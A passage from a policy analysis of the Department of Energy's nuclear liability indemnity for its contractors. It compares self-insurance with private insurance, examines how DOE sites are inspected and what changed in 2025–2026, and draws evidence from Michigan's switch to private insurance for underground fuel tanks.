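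These statements come from organisations that receive the indemnity free and risked nothing by making them. A little evidence comes from how contractors behaved when the government's authority to grant new indemnities lapsed from August 1987 to August 1988. During that year DOE extended five expiring contracts with a substitute, a discretionary indemnity under a defence law, Public Law 85-804. At least one major contractor refused the substitute and turned down a contract to develop a nuclear power system. So contractors do care about the terms, some of them a great deal. But the lapse did not test whether they would work with no indemnity, or with one that left them a modest share of the loss.

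The choice is also less stark than DOE has warned. For ordinary accidents, DOE reimburses its contractors for claims by outsiders unless their managers acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or failed to use prudent business judgement. DOE said in the earlier report that it could be expected to treat nuclear claims in much the same way without the indemnity. If so, the indemnity mainly adds cover for bad management, automatic cover for suppliers, and money that does not depend on an appropriation. The last may matter most to a contractor, because ordinary reimbursement could run out when claims were largest.

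If the good contractors left, DOE expects worse ones would replace them. The contractors' group adds that federal employees might do the work instead, and that injured people would then have to sue the government under a law that greatly limits what they can recover.

### Why the insurers decline

ANI has become less willing to insure DOE facilities. In January 1998 it said it would consider covering them but could not guarantee a policy. By August 2001 it thought coverage unlikely for any site already operating, and it still held that view twenty years later. Palaia (2021), ANI's vice president for underwriting, wrote that the pool had "routinely declined" requests to cover DOE contractors, with few exceptions for firms that also served the commercial industry.

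Palaia gives several reasons. Many DOE facilities have had decades of troubled operations and lawsuits, including suits under the federal law on cleaning up toxic waste. Some sites have had both military and commercial uses, which complicates private insurance. Most sites probably have contamination that nobody has fully mapped, and it is hard to tell whether a person's exposure came from old contamination or from work done after a policy began.

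Any insurer would also worry about claims from old exposures. Cancers caused by radiation can appear decades after exposure, so a policy that began in 2021 could attract claims about releases in the 1950s. The records that might settle such claims are often missing. Guttman reports that those who exposed workers, soldiers and citizens to radiation during the Cold War too often failed to monitor them or keep adequate records. An insurer paying claims from the start would have had a financial reason to insist on monitoring and good records.

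Most of these objections concern what happened at the sites long ago, so they would not apply to a new building on clean land. Palaia wrote that ANI remains open to insuring a new DOE facility, subject to the same review as a commercial plant, though it could not promise a policy or an amount of coverage. For old sites, the government could in principle keep the old liabilities and let insurers cover only new releases. DOE made a similar division when it began leasing disused facilities to private companies. If a nuclear incident occurred near old material, DOE would generally presume that the old material had caused it and would pay.

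Insurers refuse to cover DOE's existing sites. ANI has offered to cover new ones, but neither DOE nor its contractors have much reason to accept. DOE does not carry nuclear liability insurance or require its contractors to buy it, and a contractor with a free indemnity for over $10 billion gains little from a private policy for a few hundred million.

### Is self-insurance cheaper?

DOE's cost argument rests on ANI's 1998 estimate. ANI would have offered up to $200 million of cover, the most it could then write at any one facility, for a premium of $500,000 to $2 million a year. DOE multiplied this premium by about 60 prime contractors to get $30 million to $120 million a year, not counting subcontractors. It called the cost "astronomically high". The cover would have equaled about 2 percent of the indemnity, which was then $9.43 billion, and would have excluded weapons, on-site cleanup and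 damage to the insured facility.

The quoted price was not extraordinary for ANI. It works out at $2,500 to $10,000 a year for each million dollars of cover. In 2025 a commercial site with one reactor paid about $2,200 for the same amount of cover, so the bottom of ANI's range was close to what a power plant pays and the top was between four and five times as much. The number of policies may be too high, because contractors working at the same site might have been able to share one.

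The 2 percent figure is not a strong objection in itself either, because a small first-loss layer is enough to give an insurer a reason to inspect. ANI's policy supplies only about 3 percent of the money available after an accident at a commercial plant, and ANI's engineers still inspect the plants.

The Department of Energy had no new estimate from ANI for its 2023 report, but it argued that its payments since the 1998 report were lower than any likely premiums over the same period. The contractors' group had made a similar calculation, comparing two settlements totalling $453 million with 28 years of premiums, which would have come to between $840 million and $3.36 billion. The $453 million excludes a third settlement, of $20 million, with workers and frequent visitors at a uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio.

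The 2023 report gives figures for three cases. DOE's contractors settled with landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado for $375 million. A jury awarded about $545,000 to two people exposed to emissions from the Hanford site in Washington State. In May 2019, a subcontractor for Los Alamos National Laboratory accidentally broke open a sealed capsule of radioactive caesium at the University of Washington. At most 1.25 curies escaped, but more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out, and the incident cost about $150 million, including cleanup and rebuilding.

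Together these come to about $526 million. Twenty-four years of premiums at ANI's lowest price would have cost $720 million, so DOE's claim holds for the sums it names. But the list is incomplete by DOE's own description. DOE gives no total for the other claims it settled with Hanford plaintiffs, who numbered several thousand, or for the contractors' legal costs, which it also covers. Less than $200 million of such costs would erase the difference.

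However, comparing premiums with payments is wrong because it ignores what insurers would have paid. The table corrects for this by assuming that insurers would have covered the whole University of Washington leak and paid their full $200 million towards Rocky Flats. The first assumption is generous, since a liability policy might have excluded some of the cleanup.

| | At $500,000 per contractor | At $2 million per contractor |
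|---|---|---|
| Premiums for 60 contractors over 24 years | $720 million | $2,880 million |
| Net cost if insurers paid for the university leak | $570 million | $2,730 million |
| Net cost if they also paid $200 million for Rocky Flats | $370 million | $2,530 million |

The middle row is more realistic because the Rocky Flats lawsuit began in 1990, and no insurer would have sold a policy in 1998 that covered releases already under litigation. In that row, private insurance would have cost the government $24 million to $114 million a year more than paying the claims itself.

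Refunds like those that commercial plants receive could have narrowed the gap. If ANI had put three-quarters of DOE's premiums into its reserve and returned everything not spent on claims, the net cost would have fallen to a quarter of the premiums, or between $7.5 million and $30 million a year. DOE would have waited ten years for each refund and lost the interest.

Self-insurance therefore looks cheaper even after these corrections, but DOE's comparison leaves out the value of inspection. At $24 million a year, the government would have paid about $400,000 per contractor for an outside engineer's judgement of the site and for pressure to act on it. That spending could pay for itself by preventing losses the policy would not have covered, such as a contaminated building, an injured worker or an accident far above $200 million.

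Preventing very large accidents would probably not justify the expense on its own. To be worth $24 million a year, the inspections would have to cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident somewhere in DOE's complex by about half a percentage point, and DOE's sites have not had an accident on that scale since the Act began. Preventing smaller, more common losses might justify the expense, but nobody appears to have estimated how many an insurer's engineers would have prevented.

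### Who would have paid a surcharge for danger?

DOE said in its 1983 report that it self-insured because the government would end up paying for any insurance it required its contractors to buy. Most of them work under contracts that reimburse their allowable costs, meaning the costs the contract lets them charge to the government, and DOE said it would treat premiums as allowable.

Because DOE would have reimbursed the premiums, charging contractors according to risk would have given them no financial reason to be careful. Suppose ANI had charged a careful contractor $500,000 and a careless one $2 million. The careless contractor would have billed DOE for the extra $1.5 million and lost nothing, while taxpayers paid more for the more dangerous site. A contractor with a reimbursed premium is in the same position as the operator with a free indemnity in the earlier worked example, because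 the savings from any precaution go to someone else.

That would have been a particular waste because ANI said it would base DOE premiums partly on things a contractor can improve, such as the qualifications of site managers and the quality of their safety programmes, as well as on the type and location of the facility.

The insurer would have kept some influence despite reimbursement. DOE would have received a yearly price for each site from an outsider with its own money at risk, and officials would have found a sharp increase hard to explain away. ANI also told DOE in 1998 that any policy would depend on "a careful engineering evaluation" and on DOE's agreement to carry out its recommendations. Because DOE owns the sites, writes the safety rules and sets the production schedule, this outside check might have been more useful than the price signal. DOE's comparison counts the premium as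 a cost but leaves out the engineering evaluation that came with it.

DOE could also have restored the incentive by reimbursing a standard premium and leaving the contractor to pay any surcharge, which could reach $1.5 million a year on ANI's figures. Since 1988 it has also used more fixed-price contracts, under which a contractor keeps what it saves. But DOE argued that contractors would accept more of a contract's ordinary financial risk only if the government kept the nuclear risk.

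### Safety measure or subsidy?

DOE claims that the indemnity makes its contractors more careful, whereas moral hazard would make them less careful. It argues that the indemnity attracts competent firms that would otherwise stay away, and that any firm that accepts it becomes subject to DOE's nuclear safety rules and to fines for breaking them.

The first mechanism is plausible. A judgment-proof firm might take dangerous work without an indemnity, while a well-run company with a reputation and substantial assets would refuse. But once DOE has indemnified both, neither would have to pay for harm to outsiders, so the richer firm's advantage is its skill and its concern for its reputation. The second mechanism comes from the fines, not the indemnity, and Congress could have applied the fines to anyone handling DOE's nuclear material.

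DOE supports the claim by describing its contractors' record as good. The contractors' group says there is no evidence that liability protection has made anyone careless. Neither statement shows how the same contractors would have behaved if they had been liable. Because the indemnity is mandatory, DOE has no contractors without it to compare them with.

Critics have argued the opposite for as long as Congress has been renewing the Act in its present form. In the Project On Government Oversight's *Sign-on letter expressing opposition to reauthorization of the Price-Anderson Act* (2001), twelve organisations, including Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Taxpayers for Common Sense, urged senators not to renew the Act, objecting that it protects the operators of nuclear weapons facilities, as well as power companies, from financial liability. Some people who wrote to DOE in 2021 called the system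 "corporate welfare" that hides the true cost of nuclear power.

"Subsidy" is not quite the right word for the indemnity DOE gives its own contractors. Relief from liability can distort the market when it goes to a power company, which sells electricity for profit in competition with other sources. But a company that cleans up a weapons site does the government's work on the government's land, and the government would bear most of the risk under any arrangement. DOE says that without the indemnity, it would still reimburse insurance premiums and at least some of the damages.

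That reply answers the complaint about subsidy but weakens DOE's claim about safety. If the government would pay anyway, the indemnity does not create most of the moral hazard, and abolishing it would not remove much. The weak incentive comes from the wider arrangement, in which contractors run dangerous sites and bill DOE for the cost.

### Privately owned reactors under DOE agreements

The line between DOE's contractors and private industry is less clear for companies that develop new reactors with DOE's help. If the NRC licenses the reactor and the NRC's financial protection rules apply, those rules replace DOE's indemnity. Otherwise, whether DOE indemnifies the company depends on whether the project counts as contractual activity for DOE, which DOE defines as any contractual arrangement that it uses to gain a direct benefit.

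DOE generally does not indemnify a company that receives a grant and does the work at its own facility. For cooperative agreements, in which DOE takes part in the project and shares its cost, it decides case by case. It can also use an "other transaction", a flexible agreement meant to attract companies that don't usually work for the government. By January 2023 DOE had not awarded one that posed a risk of nuclear liability. It said it would include the indemnity if such an agreement replaced an ordinary purchase. If the agreement replaced financial assistance, DOE would consider facts such as where the work takes place, who benefits and how far DOE controls or regulates the work.

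DOE might or might not, therefore, indemnify a private reactor that it authorises in place of an NRC licence. If it did, the developer would not need a private insurer, just as the contractors at Hanford and Los Alamos do not. Otherwise, the developer would have to find its own insurance or bear the risk itself, and the NRC would not require it to insure, because the NRC's insurance requirement applies only to its licensees.

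ANI would be the obvious insurer to ask because most of its objections to DOE's old sites would not apply to a new reactor on uncontaminated land. Even if DOE also granted the indemnity, it could require ANI's approval before authorising the reactor, which would put an insurer's engineers on site from the beginning.

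## Who inspects DOE contractors, and what is missing?

Several government bodies inspect DOE's sites, but no insurer does. Officials from a local field office watch each site. The Office of Enterprise Assessments, at DOE headquarters, sends its own teams and can fine contractors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an agency outside DOE, advises on the weapons sites, including old ones such as Hanford, where most of the work is now cleanup. The field offices and Enterprise Assessments answer to the Secretary of Energy, who is also responsible for getting the work done. Congress recognised this dual role when it told the Board to inform the Secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator" (quoted in Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

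### The field office and the fee

A field office manages the contract for a site or a group of sites. The Portsmouth Paducah Project Office, for example, oversees two former uranium enrichment sites in Ohio and Kentucky. Field office staff can see the work as it happens. They also assess whether a plant is ready before it starts up, when the contractor still has a strong reason to fix any problems they find. DOE calls this line oversight, because the same chain of managers is responsible for production and safety.

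Findings affect what the contractor earns mainly through its fee. DOE reimburses the cost of running the site and adds a fee that depends on performance. DOE's *FY2025A Fee Determination Scorecard* covers Mid-America Conversion Services (MCS), which processed leftover uranium at both sites, for the eight months to May 2025. MCS was rated "excellent" overall and received $4.9 million of a possible $5.5 million. Of the possible fee, at most $249,360 depended on regulatory compliance, while $2.3 million depended on one processing target. MCS lost about $100,000 on compliance and $325,000 on that target.

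These weights exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, because safety also affects the scores for quality and management, and DOE can cut the fee further if a contractor breaks worker safety rules. The compliance score alone gives a contractor a financial reason to improve. Over a full year at the same rate, MCS would have lost about $150,000, slightly more than the $125,000 that a hypothetical 20 percent surcharge would cost a commercial plant after ANI's refund. DOE can therefore apply about as much financial pressure as an insurer does, but the officials who apply it work for DOE, the contractor's customer.

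Pressure of this size does not always get problems fixed quickly. The Department of Energy's *Award Fee Evaluation Period 7 Determination Scorecard* (2023) noted that a significant number of cybersecurity findings at MCS had continued for more than a year.

### Enterprise Assessments

DOE calls its Office of Enterprise Assessments independent because the office does not run sites or write policy. DOE's order *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) governs the office's inspections, which cover nuclear safety, industrial safety and security, and concentrate on the most dangerous operations. Inspectors must be technically qualified and have no conflicts of interest. DOE managers and contractors must give them access to sites, staff and documents on request.

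If the inspectors find an imminent danger, they must tell the responsible DOE manager as soon as possible, and in writing within 24 hours. The manager must then reduce the risk. For ordinary findings, DOE's managers approve the plan for fixing the problem, and Enterprise Assessments reviews the plan only if the managers ask. A manager who disputes a finding can take it as far as the Deputy Secretary, the department's second most senior official. ANI's engineers also leave repairs to the plant's owner, but the owner cannot overrule ANI on the premium.

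The Department of Energy's enforcement staff investigate possible violations of nuclear safety rules, including some that workers report (Department of Energy, *Office of Nuclear Safety Enforcement*). They can send a warning letter instead of seeking a fine. In July 2026 they wrote to Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos National Laboratory, about how it left sealed radioactive sources out of its calculations when it classified facilities by hazard (Department of Energy, *Enforcement Letter, Triad National Security, LLC*, 2026).

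DOE can fine only the contractors it indemnifies and their subcontractors and suppliers. In 2025, the maximum fine for a worker safety violation was $121,876, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately, according to the rule text in CustomsMobile's *Enforcement*. DOE can reduce a nuclear safety fine if the contractor reported the problem itself, and by a further 50 percent if it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. At weapons sites, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, considers the enforcement director's recommendation and decides whether to issue a notice of violation. On August 25, 2026, NNSA issued a preliminary notice to its Savannah River contractor over an accident a year earlier in which a worker lost a thumb, according to NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026).

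### One finding, from discovery to fine

MCS's plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, converts depleted uranium hexafluoride, a by-product of enrichment, into a more stable oxide. The process also produces hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic, so the plant has detectors and alarms for leaks. On April 26, 2022, workers did a required test of this equipment, and a maintenance supervisor signed the work order to confirm that the test was satisfactory. He was still a trainee, and MCS's rules did not allow trainees to sign such approvals. He had not yet done the required reading on electrical safety or protective equipment. MCS certified him a little over two weeks later.

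The Department of Energy's *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026) gives the dates of what followed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May and June 2022 | The field office finds the problem during a readiness assessment |
| July 2022 | The field office reports it |
| August 31, 2023 | Enforcement staff send MCS a summary of a wider investigation |
| November 2, 2023 | DOE and MCS hold an enforcement conference |
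| February 20, 2024 | DOE issues a preliminary notice |
| April 22, 2024 | MCS contests all the violations |
| January 15, 2026 | DOE issues the final notice and imposes $393,000 |

The total consisted of $131,000 for each of three violations. The violation for poor training was based on the supervisor's signature and on at least five transfers of hydrogen fluoride that MCS made with no qualified operator present. Another was issued because workers used a crane whose inspection was overdue, and the third because MCS failed to deal with the reasons this happened.

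MCS argued that the signature did not matter because four qualified mechanics had done the test. DOE replied that the supervisor had certified a safety requirement he was not qualified to certify. It refused to reduce the fine because MCS had not found the pattern of training failures itself. DOE acknowledged that none of the violations had endangered the public or workers outside the plant's immediate vicinity. MCS had 30 days to accept the notice, request a hearing or go to court.

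The field office found the problem within about two months, but the fine came more than three and a half years after the test. It equalled about 8 percent of the fee MCS earned in the eight months to May 2025. MCS was probably no longer running the plant by the time it was fined. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, had reported that a new contractor would take over in early October 2025.

Two of MCS's parent companies won more work at the plant despite the case. ExchangeMonitor (2022) listed the companies behind MCS as Atkins, Westinghouse and Fluor. In November 2024, nine months after the preliminary notice, DOE awarded the next contract, worth $2.3 billion, to a new company that included units of Atkins and Westinghouse, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Awards Portsmouth Paducah Project Office Operations and Site Mission Support Contract*. Forming a new company for each contract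 makes it harder to link a poor record to the owners, although DOE could still consider the parents' past performance when it chooses a contractor.

ANI would be unlikely to suspend a commercial plant's cover over one improper signature. But it could take the finding into account when it next set the premium, so it would not need several years to act.

### The Safety Board

In 1988, the year it made the DOE indemnity mandatory, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board because of growing concern about how well DOE protected workers and the public at weapons sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the board in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) as the only federal agency providing independent safety oversight at nuclear sites, meaning DOE's defence sites.

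The Board cannot give orders or fine anyone. DOE can reject its recommendations but must respond publicly, so the Board relies on embarrassment, much as INPO does in the commercial industry. INPO, however, could take an ignored warning to the NRC, which can shut a plant down. The Board's warnings go to Congress and to the Secretary, who runs the programme being criticised.

By law the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It lost its quorum in early 2025, when Joyce Connery retired. Thomas Summers finished his term on October 18, 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The Board still had one member in August 2026, according to a campaign appeal reposted in nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense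 Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). After a year without a quorum, the Board could offer DOE only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO. DOE had never been bound by the Board's formal recommendations either, but it did have to answer them publicly.

The Board's staff have kept working. Before he left, Summers gave senior officials limited powers, including the authority to set reporting requirements for DOE. On October 10, 2025, the Board sent DOE a report on safety at PF-4, the plutonium plant at Los Alamos, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty 2025).

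The Board's access has become a problem too. According to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the Nevada nuclear site, the Board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. Without the schedules, inspectors cannot plan to be present for the most dangerous work. According to the campaign appeal, DOE has also restricted the Board's resident inspectors at weapons facilities, including Los Alamos.

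DOE has limited the Board's access before. GAO found that a 2018 DOE order included restrictions on information that had no basis in law, and DOE replaced the order in June 2020, according to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*. But GAO also noted that earlier assessments had blamed a decline in the Board's effectiveness largely on bad relations among its members, and that the Board had since dealt with most of the problems they identified.

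### What did GAO find, and would an outside regulator be better?

GAO examined DOE's regulation of itself in *Nuclear Safety* (2008). At the time, contractors ran more than 200 high-hazard nuclear facilities for DOE, and only one safety office, the Office of Health, Safety and Security, was meant to be independent of the officials in charge of the work. GAO judged the office against what it considered the key elements of effective independent oversight and concluded that it fell short. Enterprise Assessments now does the office's inspection and enforcement work.

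DOE did not include the office in reviews of the safety basis for new facilities or major modifications, according to *Nuclear Safety*. A safety basis is the analysis of what could go wrong at a facility and the controls meant to prevent it. The independent inspectors therefore had no formal say in DOE's decisions about whether a new design was safe enough. According to Bellona, an environmental organisation, GAO also criticised the office because some safety problems recurred despite its enforcement and because it restricted public access to safety information. DOE restricted the information partly for security and partly to avoid alerting contractors to possible enforcement.

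According to a news release from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, GAO found that at least 31 of 205 facilities, about 15 percent, had operated for extended periods without meeting nuclear safety licensing requirements. DOE strongly contested the report, Lobsenz wrote in the trade publication *Defense Daily*. The count of non-compliant facilities is more useful than GAO's verdict on independence, which depends on how separate one thinks an internal office has to be. DOE had let these facilities keep running, though non-compliance does not mean they were close to an accident.

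A later GAO review examined an effort to eliminate or combine DOE safety requirements that the department considered unclear or duplicative. According to Safety+Health's *Better analysis of DOE safety reforms needed, GAO says*, GAO found that the benefits were unclear and that the reforms had not fully addressed some safety concerns, including weak federal oversight. GAO recommended a cost-benefit analysis, and DOE agreed.

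Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House committee in 2008, said that without strong independent oversight "self-regulation is bound to fail". One remedy would be to hand regulation to an agency outside DOE, such as the NRC, which already licenses some DOE facilities and activities. In 2008 GAO made a more modest recommendation, that DOE strengthen its own office so that the public could have more confidence in DOE's ability to regulate itself.

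An outside regulator could stop work without stopping its own programme, which neither a field office nor Enterprise Assessments can do. It would have to learn about some very unusual facilities, and its inspectors would need security clearances. DOE would still pay for most of the changes the regulator ordered, because DOE reimburses its contractors' costs, and it might resist them for that reason. The regulator would be independent, as an insurer is, but it would not have an insurer's financial stake because it would not pay claims after an accident.

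### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 DOE has been moving away from outside checks. Much of what its inspectors enforce comes from internal orders, which DOE can change without asking for public comment (Michigan Public 2026, an NPR report). DOE rewrote orders for its Reactor Pilot Program, which puts new reactors, including some outside the national laboratories, under DOE's authority. It shared the new versions with ten companies in the program, but the public did not know they existed until NPR obtained copies. DOE later told NPR, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it had published them. The rewritten orders included a version of the independent oversight order, which sets the rules for inspectors.

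In March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright also ordered changes to how DOE approves construction projects, using ideas from the directors of all 17 national laboratories, according to Zhang's *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (2025). For projects of $300 million to $1 billion, he limited independent reviews to those required at specific decision points, GAO reported in *Department of Energy* (2026).

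The largest set of changes came on August 13, 2026, under an initiative first called Project Velocity. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 revised or cancelled directives, though two members of Congress counted 50. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says DOE is removing outdated and duplicative requirements, as Congress, GAO and others have recommended for more than 30 years, while keeping strong oversight. Simpler rules could well improve safety if they leave inspectors and engineers more time for serious hazards. But ExchangeMonitor's earlier *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026), citing a senior manager at Los Alamos, described the aim as speeding up nuclear weapons work.

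The most important change for independent inspection is in the order governing Enterprise Assessments, which now bars the office from assessing a topic that someone else covered in the previous 12 months or plans to cover in the next 12. The office must also avoid duplicating work that is subject to a contractor assurance system, the contractor's own programme for finding and correcting its problems.

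The effect will depend on how DOE interprets this rule. Enterprise Assessments can still evaluate the assurance systems and investigate serious doubts about earlier assessments. But if DOE treats most safety work as covered by those systems, the office will have little left to inspect directly. Less than seven months before it approved the new order, DOE published its conclusion that the contractor's assurance programme in the MCS case should have caught the training failures and had not. ANI also avoids repeating other inspectors' work, but those inspectors are the NRC and INPO, not the plant's owner.

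According to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I*, three DOE safety orders were also removed from the laboratory's contract on August 18, 2026. They covered safety and health reporting, reporting of unusual occurrences, and handling of professional disagreements about safety. The orders on accident investigations and employee concerns remained. DOE may collect the same information in other ways, but enforcement depends heavily on that information. DOE's enforcement policy describes early reporting by contractors as the programme's most important goal.

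In a letter of November 20, 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund DOE, asked its acting inspector general to investigate the changes (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They asked whether contractors drafted any of the new language and whether losing standardised data could expose taxpayers to higher long-term liability. The second question matters for the DOE indemnity because the government would pay for problems it failed to notice. In September, a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators had unanimously approved letters describing the safety rollback and the obstruction of independent oversight as an "urgent threat", according to *New Mexico lawmakers warn of 'urgent threat' over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (nuclear-news, 2026).

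### How do the inspectors compare with an insurer?

The table applies the five questions from the first section to each inspector.

| Question | Field office | Enterprise Assessments | Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it lose money in an accident? | DOE does, but the inspectors' office may not | DOE does, but the inspectors' office may not | No |
| Is it independent? | Of the contractor only | Of the contractor and the site's DOE managers, but not of the Secretary | Of the contractor and of DOE |
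| Can it get in? | Yes | Yes, on request, though the 2026 order narrows what it may examine | Only partly, by its chair's account |
| Can it impose a cost? | Yes, through the fee | Yes, through fines, though NNSA decides at weapons sites | No |
| Does it understand the technology? | Yes | Yes, the order requires it | Yes, through its technical staff |

No inspector of DOE contractors is both independent of DOE and able to penalize them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is independent but has no power to penalize. An insurer like American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is independent and can penalize the companies it covers, although its premiums are small and it covers only a fraction of the losses from a large accident.

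DOE arguably has a strong incentive to inspect well, because on paper it has far more at stake than any private insurer. It indemnifies its contractors, and because it owns the sites, it also bears the cost of wrecked buildings, cleanup and lost production, none of which ANI's liability policy would cover.

But the officials who decide how much to spend on safety do not pay these costs. A programme manager who wanted the $30,000 precaution from the first section's example would have to find the money in this year's budget, while the saving would go to the Treasury, perhaps decades later. Neighbours of the Rocky Flats plant sued in 1990 over earlier releases and were still in court in 2015. Few of the officials who could have prevented those releases would still have been in their jobs when the government paid.

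Insurers' employees also change jobs before claims arrive, but insurers charge for the risk every year, so the owner of a plant that becomes more dangerous should pay more straight away. The indemnity does not make a DOE programme pay more each year for running a more dangerous site. A manager who postpones maintenance therefore sees the saving in the budget but not the added risk.

Officials have other reasons to prevent accidents. A serious one could end careers, bring hearings in Congress and close a plant that the department needs. These consequences would come quickly, so they should make DOE fairly careful about sudden, visible accidents. They do much less to discourage slow leaks, poor exposure records and contamination that nobody will notice for years. Most of the releases behind the Rocky Flats and Hanford claims happened before Congress created the Board and the fines in 1988,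 so they are weak evidence about today's inspectors. But a yearly premium would have made losses of this kind visible sooner.

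## Do accidents increase when public cover replaces private insurance?

The closest test comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations. Steel tanks corrode and can leak fuel into drinking water. In the late 1980s several American states set up public funds to pay for these leaks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims and sent tank owners to private insurers in 1995, while neighbouring Illinois and Indiana kept theirs. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that reported leaks then fell much further in Michigan than in either neighbour. Michigan moved from public to private cover, the reverse of the change considered here, but the same incentives should apply both ways.

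### The fuel tank experiment

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million per leak for cleanup and harm to other people. They could do this through an insurer or a state fund. State funds typically charged owners $100 a year per tank and got most of their money from a tax on motor fuel. The fee was the same for a rusting tank beside a well as for a new double-walled one. For the owner, this was nearly as generous as the DOE indemnity, which has no fee.

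The funds had some power to refuse claims from owners who broke the technical rules, but a federal official told Yin and colleagues that, from what he had heard, they did not always use it. Owners and state legislators saw payment as an entitlement, and withholding money would have delayed the cleanups the funds existed to pay for. Congress faced a similar difficulty when it considered excluding gross negligence from the DOE indemnity.

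By the mid-1990s claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon to keep its fund running. In Michigan the public opposed another tax increase, so from July 1, 1995 every owner needed private insurance.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year to cover a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and it added 10 to 20 percent if the site had leaked before. Some owners could not get cover. Yin and colleagues compared three insurers' 1997 prices for a set of three bare steel tanks from 1975. One insurer declined, and the others quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year. Insuring a new fibreglass set cost between $825 and $1,350.

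These differences in premiums were small compared with the cost of new tanks, which Yin and colleagues put at about $100,000 per site, but they could still lead an owner to replace old tanks sooner. Yin and colleagues estimated that replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early would cost an owner an extra $2,700 or so and save about $3,300 in premiums. Under a state fund, the owner would have paid the extra $2,700 without any saving on premiums.

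The study used records on about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. It measured leaks per 100 sites, counting every site that had operated since 1986, including those that later closed. It left 1995 out of the averages because Michigan changed its rules halfway through that year.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
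| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal law required owners to upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, that saved about $400 million.

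This estimate assumes that, without the switch, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Since Michigan started with a higher rate, one could equally assume that it would have fallen by the same percentage. Michigan would then have had about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites a year after 1995, and the switch would have prevented closer to 2,000 leaks, worth about $250 million. The effect is still large, but its size depends on an assumption that can't be tested.

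About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their leak rate dropped from 8.08 to 3.51, while the rate at similar sites in Illinois fell from 6.27 to 3.72. The Michigan sites also cut their number of tanks by 16 percent. The number of tanks over 20 years old at each site stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31 percent in Illinois.

The other half came from closures. Roughly the same share of sites closed in each state, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier than the ones that closed in Illinois. An insurer that charges more for a dangerous site, or refuses to cover it, helps drive it out of business. A government that has decided it needs a particular laboratory or weapons plant would be less willing to let it close, and would be left with the safety improvements an insurer could achieve at sites that stay open.

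Gas stations were also a promising place for insurers to improve safety. Many were small, judgment-proof businesses, meaning they could not pay for the damage from a bad leak. *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* points out that small firms can also ignore safety rules because regulators don't have the staff to monitor everyone. Most large DOE contractors, by contrast, could survive a moderate accident, and DOE officials are at their sites every day.

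### How far can the result be trusted?

Most comparisons of insured and uninsured firms suffer from self-selection. For example, banks that joined a state deposit insurance scheme in Kansas were more likely to fail than banks that stayed out, but nobody could tell whether insurance made banks reckless or reckless banks were more likely to join. The tank study mostly avoids this problem because practically every owner joined the subsidised fund in states that offered one, and every owner in the other states had to find another way to comply. A decline in leaks also doesn't explain Michigan's switch, since analysts there expected more than 3,000 further claims by the end of 1998.

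Yin and colleagues doubt that privately insured owners hid their leaks to avoid higher premiums. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak within a day risked a fine of $11,000 for each day of delay, and an insurer could cancel the cover of anyone who lied about past leaks. Buyers normally test the soil before buying a site, and regulators require an inspection when an owner removes a tank. These are good reasons to think that concealment was uncommon, though Yin and colleagues had no direct count of unreported leaks.

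They give less attention to the possibility that owners reported leaks early. The legislature voted in 1994 to close the fund, and a site that failed a soil test was hard to insure, so owners had good reason to test their tanks while the state would still pay. Any old leaks found then would have raised the count before the switch, or fallen in the omitted year, and would have been missing from the count afterwards. The effect of early reporting should fade, however, and Michigan's rate stayed below that of Illinois in most of the next eight years.

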